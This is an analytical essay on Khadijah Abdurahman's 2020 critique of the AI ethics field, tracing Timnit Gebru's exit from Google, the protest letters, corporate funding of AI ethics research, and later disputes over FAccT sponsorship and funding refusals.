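# Khadijah Abdurahman's essay "On the Moral Collapse of AI Ethics"

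## Gebru's dismissal and the AI ethics field in December 2020

J. Khadijah Abdurahman published the essay "On the Moral Collapse of AI Ethics" on 8 December 2020. Six days earlier, Google had forced out Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led the company's Ethical AI team and was one of its few Black research scientists. Thousands of people signed a protest against Google, while Abdurahman criticized the AI ethics field itself.

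AI ethics here means the research and professional field that studies harms of AI systems, such as bias, surveillance and lack of accountability. Its members work in universities, companies and non-profits, and technology companies fund much of their work. Critics say this arrangement can lead to corporate capture, in which companies shape the questions, findings or institutions of the field that is supposed to scrutinise them. It can also lead to ethics washing, in which a company uses ethical talk to improve its image or ward off regulation without changing its conduct. Either can happen without the other.

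### The paper and the exit

The quarrel at Google began with a literature review. Simonite (2021) recounts in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that Gebru wrote to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, in September 2020, and that the two started a paper on large language models, which are programs that learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Margaret Mitchell, the other co-lead of her team, along with three more Google colleagues. They called the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" The parrot stands for a program that mimics language without understanding the implications of the bad language it repeats.

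"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" reported no new experiments. It collected earlier findings on the energy used to train large language models and on the difficulty of documenting biases in their training text. Both concerns were about scale. Google's BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words, and OpenAI's GPT-3, released in June 2020, on almost half a trillion. An academic who read the submitted version called it "middle of the road", but Google already used BERT in its search engine, so the paper's concerns applied to the company's main business.

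According to Simonite, the paper passed Google's internal review and was submitted to the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the field's main academic meeting. On 19 November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering, ordered Gebru to retract it or remove her name and those of several team members by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's faults and told him to read it to her without handing it over. According to Gebru's notes, the unnamed critics found the paper's treatment of some topics casual and its outlook too bleak, and said Google had engineered its own uses of the technology to avoid the pitfalls. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page reply that asked how she could revise the paper. The following Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had withdrawn it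 or removed the names.

Gebru sent two emails on 1 December. In one, she wrote to Kacholia that she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and if it set up a more transparent process for later papers. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her team was stable. The other went to an internal list for women at Google Brain, the AI lab that housed her team. In it she accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and called its diversity programmes a waste of time.

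Kacholia replied on 2 December that Google would not meet the conditions and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." She added that parts of the email to the women's list did not fit what Google expected of a manager.

Whether Gebru was fired or resigned is still disputed. Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, told staff that she had threatened to leave unless Google met her demands and that the company accepted her decision to resign, as The Hill reported in *Google CEO says company will review disputed dismissal of top AI researcher*. Gebru said she had asked to negotiate "a last date" after her vacation, and that Google cut off her email account before she got back (MIT Technology Review, 2020). She also conceded that nobody had explicitly told her she was fired, according to CTV News' *Tensions in Google's ethical AI group increase as it sends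 demands*. Both sides therefore agree that she made a conditional offer to leave. But Kacholia's message brought the date forward and gave Gebru's conduct as a reason, which looks much more like a dismissal than an accepted resignation.

The motive is harder to establish. According to Fortune (2020), Dean said the paper "ignored too much relevant research", including work on mitigating the problems it raised. He also said the authors had not followed the approval process. Many AI researchers found the first complaint odd, since authors normally just add missing citations, and FAccT's reviewers later accepted the paper. Gebru blamed racism, sexism and censorship. Simonite's sources inside Google offered other explanations: resistance to any research that came near search and advertising, a turf fight with ethics teams closer to the product groups, and some colleagues' fatigue with Gebru's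 readiness to confront people. None of these excludes the others, and six months later Simonite still could not establish who had made the decision.

### The petition and the team letter

The affair produced two protest documents, which accounts often confuse. One was a petition, "Standing with Dr. Timnit Gebru", that anyone could sign. Its signatories objected to "unprecedented research censorship", a phrase Gizmodo Australia quoted from the opening lines when about 1,500 Google employees had signed. By 15 December, over 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 people from universities, industry and civil society had signed, according to MIT Technology Review.

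They made three demands, which a student campaign, No Tech For Tyrants, later copied word for word into *Stop the Tech-Talent Pipeline! #RecruitMeNot until Google meets accountability demands*:

1. Dean, Kacholia and the others involved in rejecting the paper should meet the Ethical AI team and explain how leadership had come to reject it.
2. Google should be open with the wider public, including its users and academic colleagues, about the decision to order the paper's withdrawal.
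3. Google Research should commit itself unequivocally to research integrity and academic freedom, with clear guidelines on how it would review research.

All three concern the paper and the rules for papers. The signatories did not ask Google to rehire Gebru or to change the AI systems it was building or selling.

Alex Hanna, a senior research scientist, sent the team letter on 16 December on behalf of the Ethical AI team, which had roughly a dozen members. The six-page letter, titled "The Future of Ethical AI at Google Research", went to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, as well as to Dean and Kacholia, according to Computing's *Google's internal fight over Timnit Gebru case escalates*. Abdurahman had published her essay eight days earlier, so of the two documents she could have seen only the petition when she wrote it.

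The team asked for much more than the petitioners had. It wanted Google to offer Gebru a post at a higher level than her old one, remove Kacholia from the team's reporting chain, have Kacholia and Dean apologise to Gebru, commit publicly to academic integrity, and put management through racial literacy training, as Eidelson and Bergen (2020) reported in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*. The team also wanted Google to explain the dismissal, be open about how it reviews staff papers, and investigate its handling of employees' complaints, according to Dastin and Dave (2020) in *Google staff demand exec step aside after ethicist's firing*. WCLK's *Google AI Team Demands Ousted Black Researcher Be Rehired And Promoted* (2020), an NPR report, adds that the team wanted managers to stop calling Gebru's exit a resignation and Google to punish nobody for supporting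 her.

In the letter, Google's ethics researchers called for structural change "if the legitimacy of the field as a whole is to persevere", and insisted that their research be free to contest the company's "immediate revenue agendas". Although they thought the standing of AI ethics was at stake, they still believed that the work could be done at a reformed Google.

Google conceded little, and Gebru did not return. Pichai announced a review on 9 December. On 19 February 2021 the company fired Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential documents out of its systems. She had been running a script to collect her notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Around the same time, Dean announced that the review was over, said he was sorry Google had not handled matters "with more sensitivity", and tied executives' performance reviews to progress on diversity.

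### Who paid for the field

The field was young and had developed with close ties to technology companies. Simonite traces it to a workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, which first met in 2014, when most computer scientists assumed that people were biased and algorithms were not. In 2016 the workshop sold out a hall at New York University's law school. Most speakers looked for mathematical definitions of fairness that programmers could write into code, and said less about structural racism or economic pressure. Google and Microsoft were the only corporate sponsors that year. The conference that grew partly out of the workshop was called FAT* until 2020 and then FAccT. Its sponsors in 2019 also included DeepMind, Spotify and Twitter, and Gebru was one of its organisers.

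Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, tried to quantify this closeness. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit friendly scientists, and the paper compares what tobacco companies gained from funding universities with what technology companies might be gaining. They listed fourteen "Big Tech" companies and checked conference sponsor pages for them. FAccT had taken money from Google in each of its first three years, and from Microsoft and Facebook in two years each.

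To study individual researchers, they read the websites and CVs of all tenure-track research faculty in the computer science departments of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Anyone who had published at least one paper on ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020 counted as working on AI ethics. There were 49 such people, and 33 of them disclosed enough about their funding to classify. Nineteen of those 33 (58%) had received a grant or award directly from a Big Tech company. The figure rose to 32 (97%) when they also counted graduate funding and past employment, including internships.

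The 97% figure that people remember is probably too high. A single internship on a CV is enough to establish a tie, but ruling one out takes a complete CV, so the people left out of the count because their websites are sparse probably had ties less often. Measured against all 49, the shares are 39% for direct funding and 65% for any tie. These are minimums, and they are still high. Among faculty working on AI of any kind, 48 of the 83 with known funding had direct Big Tech money, the same 58% share as among the ethicists. The people studying the harms of AI were about as dependent on the industry as the people building it. That is bad for a field meant to scrutinise the industry, but it doesn't suggest that companies had singled out the ethicists.

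Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money changes what researchers choose to ask even when nobody intends it to. They did not claim to have found a plot. Litigation made the tobacco companies' internal papers public, but nothing comparable exists for technology companies. The counts show how widespread the ties were, but not that the ties changed any particular finding, and the four elite departments studied may not resemble the rest.

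In an interview with MIT Technology Review on 14 December, Gebru said she wanted more independent research, outside oversight, legal protection for researchers, and conferences that would rethink how much corporate money they took. She did not call for an end to ethics research inside companies. She did not consider universities a clean alternative, because they had "the same sort of very racist and sexist paradigm" and the same people moved between universities and companies.

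### Abdurahman before the essay

Abdurahman worked outside the corporate labs. She researched predictive analytics in child welfare, software that estimates which families are likely to harm or neglect a child, and led We Be Imagining, a public-interest technology project at Columbia University. She had already criticized the field in 2019 in "FAT* Be Wilin'", an essay replying to a paper from that year's FAT* conference.

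The paper, *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018), was by Sebastian Benthall and the sociologist Bruce Haynes. Fairness methods usually take a protected category as given and then balance outcomes across it. Under "demographic parity", for example, a program must give a favourable prediction equally often to both groups. Benthall and Haynes argue that racial categories are themselves rankings that states and institutions imposed on people. In their view, this leaves designers with a dilemma, because using the categories helps to perpetuate them, while ignoring them lets the program reproduce the inequality they created.

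Benthall and Haynes proposed letting an algorithm find the groups. It would add up data on the physical appearance (perhaps from photographs), class and national origin of each neighbourhood's residents. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, would then find the combination of traits on which neighbourhoods differ most. Each person would get a score on that combination, a cut-off would divide people into groups, and those groups would replace race in the fairness calculation. A second version does the same with pairs of people connected in a social network. Benthall and Haynes neither built nor tested the method, and they admitted that its groups might not match what anyone recognises as race.

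*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), written by Hanna, Emily Denton, Andrew Smart and Jamila Smith-Loud for the January 2020 conference, brought Abdurahman's reply into the academic literature. They agreed with Benthall and Haynes that fairness researchers had treated race as a fixed attribute of individuals, but doubted that replacing race with "race-like" groups was the remedy. They argued that race has power in the world however people constructed it, so replacing it avoids dealing with the problem. Groups inferred from housing segregation may also mean little in a courtroom or a school. They also expected people to read the new groups as race anyway, as customers of genetic testing companies already do with ancestry results.

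They then introduced Abdurahman as one of the abolitionist critics, who want to dismantle policing, prisons and the technologies that serve them rather than reform them. The field's best-known controversy was over whether the errors of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, fell more heavily on Black people. They quote her 2019 essay, where she argues that it is not enough to contest how an algorithm generates its protected classes. She says people should "viscerally reject the notion human beings should be placed in cages", an objection that would apply even if the risk score were perfectly fair.

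Hanna and her colleagues agreed with her only in part. They used the passage to ask who classifies people and for what purpose, but they still defended measuring race, because without it nobody can tell whom a system fails. All four worked at Google when they wrote this, and Hanna sent the team letter eleven months after the conference.

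## What the essay argues about protest, race and complicity

Scholars who cite "On the Moral Collapse of AI Ethics" quote almost none of it. Steinhoff (2023), in *AI ethics as subordinated innovation network*, quotes only the words "moral collapse", which he presents as one practitioner's description of a field he considers empty. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, cite the essay twice without quoting it. They cite it first, alongside another work, to support their claim that AI ethics reinforces white supremacy, and again where they write that FAccT has met the needs of technology firms and failed people facing struggles, some of them life-threatening, that technology platforms cause or worsen.

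This evidence is thin because a citation at the end of a sentence doesn't show how much of the sentence comes from the work cited. Young and colleagues also thank Abdurahman for conversations in 2021, so their reading of the essay may reflect what she told them later. Still, it is fairly safe to say that in 2020 she accused the field of a moral failure, connected that failure to race, and thought the field had neglected people in real danger.

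Abdurahman (2021) restated her case more clearly a year later in *A Body of Work That Cannot Be Ignored*, published in the technology magazine Logic. She also explained parts of it in an interview with Hanna and Lilly Irani, an academic who organises with online pieceworkers, which Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) published in *Economies of Virtue*. Some of the 2021 text probably goes beyond the essay. Within weeks of publishing the essay, she told Ben Tarnoff of Logic that she wanted to "move beyond calling out the failure of the status quo", which suggests that the essay mostly made accusations and that she proposed remedies later.

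### The Franck Report and the petition

In June 1945 a committee led by the physicist James Franck, whose members worked on the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, urged the US government not to use the bomb against Japan. They proposed either demonstrating it on a desert or barren island or keeping its existence secret as long as possible. They also warned of a nuclear arms race. Two months later the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

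In 2021 Abdurahman wrote that Gebru's dismissal reminded her of these physicists. She thought they understood the weapon better than anyone but misjudged the government they were addressing. They waited "until the final hour to pen a letter" when they could have taken their knowledge "out of the lab and into the commons" and built a mass movement. In her view, the petition for Gebru rested on the same misunderstanding and was "in no way commensurate with the threat we face". She argued that companies like Google are building technologies that concentrate power, deepen hierarchies and speed up the ecological crisis. If their business depends on this, their executives have little reason to heed appeals to conscience.

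She dates the thought to December 2020, but neither Steinhoff nor Young and colleagues attribute the comparison to the essay. She also misdescribes the petition, writing in 2021 that the petitioners "demanded both her [Gebru's] reinstatement and an apology". The petition's text, as copied into *Stop the Tech-Talent Pipeline! #RecruitMeNot until Google meets accountability demands*, contains neither demand. Both appear in the Ethical AI team's later letter, so she probably merged the two documents in hindsight. The mistake hardly weakens her criticism that the petitioners asked for too little, because they asked for clear guidelines on reviewing papers, which is a smaller demand than Gebru's reinstatement.

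In both cases, experts on a technology asked the institution developing it to restrain itself, and its leaders went ahead more or less as planned. The physicists look rather better in the comparison, because they objected to the use of the weapon itself, while the Google petitioners objected to the treatment of a paper and not to the language models.

But the physicists were in a much weaker position. They wrote in secret during a war, and taking what they knew "into the commons" would have been a serious crime. The Google petition was public from the start, and thousands of people outside the company signed it. FAccT published the disputed paper in March 2021, though VentureBeat noted that no author was listed under Google's name. The physicists also had little left to withhold, since the bomb was about a month from its first test. Google needed its researchers' work every day and had to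 compete with other companies for them. Its employees could therefore have backed their demands by refusing to work, and the lack of any such threat in the petition is a better criticism of it than the one Abdurahman draws from 1945.

The comparison also fits poorly with a later part of the essay, where Abdurahman questions the idea of catastrophe as a single event. She draws on the scholar SA Smythe, who argues that the catastrophe that began with European contact with the Americas in 1492 has never ended. If so, there is no "final hour" to wait for, and a bomb is a poor model for the harms that concern her most.

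### Labour, ideas and branding

In 2021 Abdurahman accused big technology companies of taking "labor, ideas, and branding from Black people" and discarding those people without consequence. Her examples were Gebru and the Amazon workers in Bessemer, Alabama, who were organising against what she called "plantation conditions". She attributed both to racial capitalism, the view that capitalism depends on racial hierarchy to extract labour and value.

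Of the three, labour is easiest to see at Bessemer and ideas are easiest to see in Gebru's case. Young and colleagues describe an episode that shows what Abdurahman may mean by branding. At the January 2020 conference in Barcelona, Google's ethics team rented a flower shop outside the hall for a "zine fair", a day of stalls and workshops by activist groups. One was the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which opposes police surveillance in Los Angeles. Young and colleagues consider the fair the conference's most successful attempt to feature activists, and say it made Google look radical to the people attending. Google forced out Gebru, who co-led the team, eleven months later.

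Gebru and a warehouse worker were still in very different positions. Gebru had a senior research post and a public reputation. An article in Logic uses the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's term "contradictory class locations" for people like her, who stand between capital and labour and can side with either. Gebru sided with labour. *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* (Noema, 2022), which she wrote with a former Amazon worker and others, contrasts AI researchers on six-figure salaries with workers behind AI systems who earn as little as $1.46 an hour after tax. It argues that AI ethics should prioritise support for workers' organising across borders. The link Abdurahman drew is therefore best read as a proposal for an alliance, since losing a job at Google does not create one by itself.

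Abdurahman also put race at the centre because, she wrote in 2021, computer scientists treat it mainly as a social consequence of technology, when it is "constitutive of technology". If race were only a consequence, engineers could fix a facial recognition system that makes more mistakes on darker faces by correcting those mistakes. Abdurahman follows Simone Browne's book *Dark Matters*, which traces facial recognition back to the ways slavers identified captives on the Middle Passage, the crossing from Africa to the Americas. On this account, the wish to identify and control Black people helped produce the technology, and equal error rates would leave that purpose intact, much as people would still have been put in the cages she objected to in 2019 if the risk score had been fair.

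The history fits surveillance well, but Abdurahman makes the claim about technology in general. Her point that language models make dominant languages the default and speed the erasure of marginalised ones describes an effect of the technology. Her better example is Julian Posada's account of Venezuelans who label data for low pay, work that AI depends on. Here inequality comes before the product and helps make it possible, although poverty and nationality may explain as much of that case as race does.

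### Experts, ethics courses and Black study

Gebru had already accused AI ethics researchers of a kind of extraction in her *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019). She recounted how two Black women, Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, exposed systematic problems with Amazon's products while many academics went on publishing about ethics in the abstract. She argued that a field further marginalises harmed communities when it uses their pain and ideas to advance the careers of people with power. She saw AI ethics heading towards "parachute science", in which outsiders drop into a community, take what they need and leave.

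In 2021 Abdurahman extended the charge of complicity to the field's celebrated critics. She warned against uncritically championing "the most popular among us", as if their standing could undo the "colonial entanglements" in much research on technology. She also criticised corporate-funded initiatives that absorb radical ideas without supporting anyone who would act on them. She did not claim to be exempt. In the interview with Phan and colleagues, she said she did not think anyone could be free of moral implication. That makes the charge harder to use against anyone in particular, because it applies to everyone. She answered that people should still refuse some funders and partners outright.

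A survey of the field's published papers supports one part of the accusation, the charge of neglect. For *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) read papers from FAccT and a sister conference, AI, Ethics, and Society, looking for concrete discussion of how a system might contribute to oppression or marginalisation. Most papers only implied harms or did not address them. However, most of the few papers at the first FAccT were concrete, and the share of papers without a concrete discussion fell at the sister conference after its first year. Young and colleagues cite the 2020 essay for a similar point about neglect. The charge of complicity is also partly about why researchers neglected these harms, which the survey cannot show.

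Abdurahman thought better training for engineers would not solve the problem. In 2021 she wrote that the narrow technical education behind computer science PhDs could not explain how technology had reorganised labour, even with the ethics courses that universities had recently added. Companies hide much of what matters, such as the working conditions that make a customer's parcel arrive so quickly. In a postscript to her text, Tarnoff offered a theory for this from the feminist philosopher Nancy Hartsock, who argued that only those whom a system dominates can fully understand it. Taken strictly, that is too strong, because a family under investigation may know exactly what child welfare software does to it without knowing how the program arrives at a score. Abdurahman allowed for this when she asked computer scientists to explain how these systems work and what changes to software or hardware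 might help.

Abdurahman wanted Black study to lead the analysis. She took the term from Smythe, who defines it as a "deeply invested commitment to Black people, Black life, Black possibility" and distinguishes it from Black Studies, the academic discipline that received heavy government funding when it began in the 1960s. She thought scholars of Black study know what "human" has meant and whom the category has excluded. She wanted them to work with the people on whom companies and governments try out new systems. She also hoped that workers, tenants and technologists would organise together and share what they knew about refusing harmful technologies or limiting the damage. She admitted that Black study had not made technology a central subject, and that abolitionist organisers, on whose work she also drew, had often overlooked how much technology strengthens prisons and policing.

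Her two fellow interviewees gave reasons to doubt that scholarship could do this. Hanna, a sociologist, said that training in her discipline, which supposedly analyses inequality, has very little to do with reducing it. If so, adding the humanities to computer science may improve descriptions of inequality without changing it. Irani did not want to leave the question of what is human to academics of any kind, and thought people would have to answer it by organising. Abdurahman replied that "the academy does not own knowledge production" and that Black study need not take the form of texts and lectures. She also said that she believed in labour organising but added, "I also don't know exactly what it means to be collective." She was honest about this gap, but it is a large one because she had faulted the Franck committee for failing to build a mass movement.

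### Whether letters can build a movement

Abdurahman asked in 2021 whether people would keep writing letters appealing to the conscience of companies and the state or build a mass movement. Google employees had already done some of both. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) traces the campaign against Project Maven, a $9 million Pentagon contract for Google to build computer vision for drones. About 4,000 employees signed a petition to cancel it. In April 2018, executives held a discussion with some of the petition's writers, but staff remained unhappy. A group of influential engineers, known as the Group of Nine, then refused to build an "air gap", a physical separation between machines, which Google needed to compete for secure government work. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

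The Maven petition did not win the campaign, which is close to what Abdurahman would predict. But it let thousands of employees see that others objected, which probably made it easier for a few to refuse. Boag and colleagues chose Maven as an example of success, so it shows that a petition can lead to stronger action, but not how often that happens.

The protest over Gebru began to develop similarly. Employees formed the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021, citing her dismissal as one reason. The students behind *#RecruitMeNot* took the petition's three demands and added a pledge not to work for Google. In March, the employee group Google Walkout for Real Change published a new letter, this time asking Congress and state legislatures to strengthen whistleblower protections for technology workers, according to The Dissenter's *Google Employees Demand Whistleblower Protections After Retaliation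 Against AI Researchers*. VentureBeat reported that Gebru had asked on Twitter, days before her dismissal, whether anyone was working on such protections for AI ethics researchers. The group also called on academic conferences to refuse papers edited by corporate lawyers and sponsorship from companies that retaliated against ethics researchers. FAccT's organisers had suspended Google's sponsorship the week before.

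This letter does not fit her description of an appeal to conscience, because a whistleblower law would protect workers whether or not their employer felt remorse. It would also make it safer for them to take knowledge out of the lab, as she wished the physicists had done. The demand is still modest. A week earlier, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had recommended government protections for AI workers, and a measure he could support was unlikely to threaten racial capitalism. The law would also do little for people with no inside knowledge to disclose, such as families scored by child welfare software.

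Later experience gives her scepticism more support. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, collected 153 actions by Google and Microsoft workers from US newspapers. Petitions and other passive internal protests made up 22% of them, the same share as anonymous leaks, though the counts are rough because newspapers miss many quiet protests. Abdalla argues that successes like Maven have become rarer, partly because companies now retaliate more and sign contracts that employees who object to the customer cannot get cancelled. Abdalla concludes that the movement needs a more radical wing alongside its moderates, which would still leave a place for letters.

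Abdurahman said in her interview with Phan and colleagues that she and Irani had been involved in a letter asking FAccT's leadership to take a position on the police and police research. The leadership refused.

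## What the essay's readers and its author did next

The letter to FAccT came a year after the essay. Until then, the essay had mostly changed Abdurahman's own circumstances, thanks to two people who responded soon after she published it.

Ben Tarnoff, one of the founders of Logic, messaged Abdurahman on Twitter in December 2020. They had never spoken, but he had just read the essay and "loved it", as he recalls in his postscript to her 2021 text. He wanted her to contribute to the magazine. She wrote back a couple of weeks later and proposed editing a whole issue instead. She wanted to cover technology policy in the global South, agroecology, and grassroots responses that went beyond a right to refuse surveillance. She also wanted Black studies to be more than a source of citations about bias. The rest of the Logic group agreed.

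Safiya Noble, a UCLA scholar who studies racism in search engines, jokingly asked Abdurahman whether she had health insurance. Abdurahman replied that she was "actually poor", she recalled in her interview with Hanna and Irani. Noble then helped her find funding, as did Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who had organised against Project Maven and co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University (NYU). By the time of the interview, Abdurahman had money from Columbia, NYU and UCLA. She already led a project at Columbia when she wrote the essay, so the new money probably came from NYU and UCLA. She said that none of the three universities set her deadlines or asked what she was doing, though she would have to find new funding for 2023.

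### From "Beacons" to Logic(s)

The issue Abdurahman edited, "Beacons", came out in December 2021. She wanted to bring together people who rarely read one another, such as scholars of Black studies who write about catastrophe and researchers who study how technology causes it. She said she had chosen "love letters over a manifesto". The contributors included Smythe, Posada and the media scholar André Brock. The issue also included a graphic story about internet shutdowns in Kashmir, a zine for tweens by the artist Neta Bomani, speculative fiction, and poetry from prison.

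Logic normally paid $250 to $500 for an essay, but "Beacons" paid $2,000 to $4,000. Abdurahman did not think $4,000 would change anyone's life, but she wanted to get cash to people who did good work and were always broke. She also divided a UCLA grant of about $50,000 among six projects, including work in Kashmir and in Oromia, a region of Ethiopia, without asking anyone for a report.

A year later, Abdurahman took over the magazine *Logic* with Xiaowei Wang, who had been on its founding staff. Abdurahman and Wang (2022) announced in *Logic(s)* that they would lead it from January 2023 under a new name, as "the first queer Black and Asian tech magazine". The old *Logic* had relied on subscriptions and mostly unpaid work, and its small budget limited how many poor and marginalised writers it could publish.

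They described their programme as "marrying our thought to the poor", by which they meant using the ideas of poor and jobless people to analyse technology, instead of treating them only as people it harms, as liberal policy debates do. They also wanted more reporting on Asia and Africa, and on software that governments use to decide who gets Medicaid, housing or refugee aid. These editorial aims are close to Abdurahman's complaint that the field neglected people in real danger. They criticised their own side too, writing that critics of technology had to stop adding "capitalism" or "white supremacy" to a story "like garnish" and start showing how the connection works.

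Incite, the Columbia institute that housed her earlier project, promised three years of administrative and other support to help make the magazine sustainable. According to Incite's *Logic(s) Magazine*, the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, which eBay's founder set up, funded the project. Young and colleagues note that Ford and MacArthur had also sponsored the 2021 edition of FAccT, the conference Abdurahman criticised.

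Incite's *Logic(s) grows its team with over twenty-five new copy editors* (2024) reports that the magazine's average issue grew from about eleven black-and-white articles to twenty-five pieces in colour, and that more than fifty people had contributed since the relaunch. Four issues appeared between September 2023 and December 2024. The magazine also worked with the American Civil Liberties Union on child welfare software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Palestinian Journalist Fellowship*, run jointly with the magazine, supports three journalists from Gaza for a year.

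The partnership with Columbia ended in 2025. In the notice for Logic(s)'s *Issue 23*, on the theme of land, the editors wrote that they had left Incite "by the skin of our teeth" and asked readers to donate, subscribe or become members. They did not explain what had happened. Three years of support starting in 2023 would have run out at about that time, so they may not have left because of a quarrel. But Incite had wanted the magazine to support itself by then, and the appeal suggests that it could not. In 2026 Logic(s) still listed "Land" as the newest digital issue in its shop. If that was the latest issue, the magazine has produced one since December 2024, though it is meant to come out twice a year.

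### Refusing Google and Koch money

After Gebru's dismissal, Hanna and others asked organisations in the field to stop taking Google's money. Queer in AI and Black in AI, which support under-represented researchers, did so, and Hanna thought that Widening NLP, a similar group for language technology, had too. Some people objected that they got only a "pittance" from Google and that their programmes would suffer without it. Hanna did not credit the essay with any of these refusals, and people angry about Gebru's dismissal hardly needed it to act. Her account does show that a boycott can hurt small groups more than Google, because a sum Google would not miss could pay for a good part of their work.

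Abdurahman herself started the next refusal. In November 2021, UCLA's Institute for Technology, Law and Policy held a conference called "Power and Accountability in Tech". The institute had received $4 million from the Charles Koch Foundation, according to Jake Goldenfein, an Australian legal scholar who was due to speak and later conducted the interview. Abdurahman was not on the programme, but she noticed the Koch connection and contacted people who were. Goldenfein, Irani and Hanna withdrew. Other speakers she knew, some of them friends, refused to withdraw.

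Whittaker had turned down an invitation because of the Koch money. The organiser then approached Irani and told her only that Whittaker couldn't do it, so Irani accepted and learned the reason later. This is a good practical argument for refusing in public, since the next person invited won't know the reason for a private refusal.

Goldenfein had doubts about withdrawing. He was little known and lived on the other side of the world, so he worried that nobody would care, and he considered using his time on the panel to talk about Koch funding instead. He withdrew once Irani and Hanna had taken the lead. The decision was easier for Irani. After ten years of such meetings, she had concluded that they made no difference, and she preferred to spend the three hours organising with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for online piecework.

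### The letter to FAccT

The letter went to FAccT's Executive Committee on 9 December 2021. It was private, so the best account of it comes from Young and colleagues, who were among its nineteen listed authors. They report four complaints:

- Authors did not have to disclose their funding.
- The conference included work on controversial technologies without any meaningful political analysis.
- It published audits of algorithms that the audited companies had sponsored and their employees had co-written.
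- Researchers from mostly white institutions in the global North were over-represented.

Irani said that the letter began with one attendee's anger, at a conference town hall, over an audit of this kind.

Abdurahman is not among the nineteen, though Irani recalled that Abdurahman was involved at the beginning. The conversations for which Young and colleagues thank her were about this letter. Abdurahman remembers a demand for a position on the police, but their summary does not mention it. The demand may have been dropped after the early drafts, or they may have counted it under controversial technologies. Irani confirmed that the leaders would not take a public stand, but she did not say on what.

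Abdurahman had a particular reason to distrust the Executive Committee. She said one of its members had helped develop the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the kind of child welfare software she studies. She had never been to FAccT and suggested that its critics hold their own conference, though she doubted enough of them would volunteer to run it. Hanna had wondered why anyone should organise around FAccT, since its leaders would just "hunker down", but Irani changed her mind. Irani thought writing the letter had forced the group to work out what was wrong with FAccT, which they would need to know before starting a rival conference.

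The Executive Committee replied to the letter, and four members of the larger Steering Committee, including Irani, wrote back asking for a strict conflict-of-interest policy to govern who could write and approve the rules on sponsorship. The Steering Committee had already been discussing the matter by email for two weeks when the letter arrived. The Executive Committee also commissioned a review of sponsorship, which appeared in July 2023.

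*FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) is the clearest evidence that the 2020 essay reached people who run the field's institutions. The evidence is modest, because Barocas and Hildebrandt list the essay among nine recent pieces they consulted but don't quote it or trace any recommendation to it. They organised their proposals around a list by Klaudia Jaźwińska, who had studied how companies fund computer science conferences.

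From 2022, FAccT asked authors for more detailed funding disclosures, which met the first complaint. That year its Steering Committee voted against having Google and Meta as sponsors, but the conference took $75,000 from DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google, and $75,000 from Amazon. Companies supplied 71% of that year's $365,000 in sponsorship. In October 2023, after another vote, FAccT amended its bylaws to require disclosures from Steering Committee members, limit what any one sponsor may give, and set conditions on the affiliations of Executive Committee appointees (FAccT 2023).

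None of these changes concerns the police. The Executive Committee had told the reviewers to consider only sponsorship of the conference, so they left out sponsored research and did not discuss whom researchers should work with.

### Complicity and bright lines

Abdurahman had wanted FAccT to adopt a bright line, meaning a funder, partner or activity that a researcher or conference refuses whatever the safeguards. She told Hanna that they could talk even though Hanna worked for Google, but would not be on the same call if Hanna worked for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. She admitted that this was awkward, since Google had ties to the Department of Defense.

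Some of Abdurahman's own funding came, through AI Now, from Minderoo, the foundation of the Australian mining magnate Andrew "Twiggy" Forrest. She called the source of the money "super evil" because, in her account, Forrest's fortune rested on land taken from Aboriginal people. She also said that he championed the use of algorithms to allocate welfare benefits, a subject that overlaps with her own research. She took the money anyway, saying that she was working in "profound resource scarcity" and felt responsible for paying the people she worked with rather than asking them for free labour.

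Goldenfein came close to calling this inconsistent when he asked whether Koch was so much worse than everyone else whose money they took. Abdurahman answered that the foundation systematically funds universities in order to weaken regulation. She added that it was not yet a normal funder of AI ethics, so a few refusals might keep it out. She said she might not feel the same about someone who spoke at a Microsoft event.

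Abdurahman thought that everyone was implicated, and she asked where a refusal could still achieve something. Minderoo's money would undermine her argument only if she had held that nobody should take tainted money. Barocas and Hildebrandt give some support to her view that everyone is implicated. They point out that many foundations are funded by fortunes made in industry and invest in the companies a conference might be trying to avoid, so replacing corporate sponsors with foundations doesn't make the money clean.

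Abdurahman's appeal to scarcity excuses a great deal. The groups that kept small sums from Google could say exactly what she said about Minderoo, and she would have little to answer. Her objection to Koch also depends on the moment, which makes it more of a tactical boycott than a fixed principle. Her refusal to work with the police and ICE is a fixed principle, because it rests on what the work does to people and would hold however badly someone needed the job.

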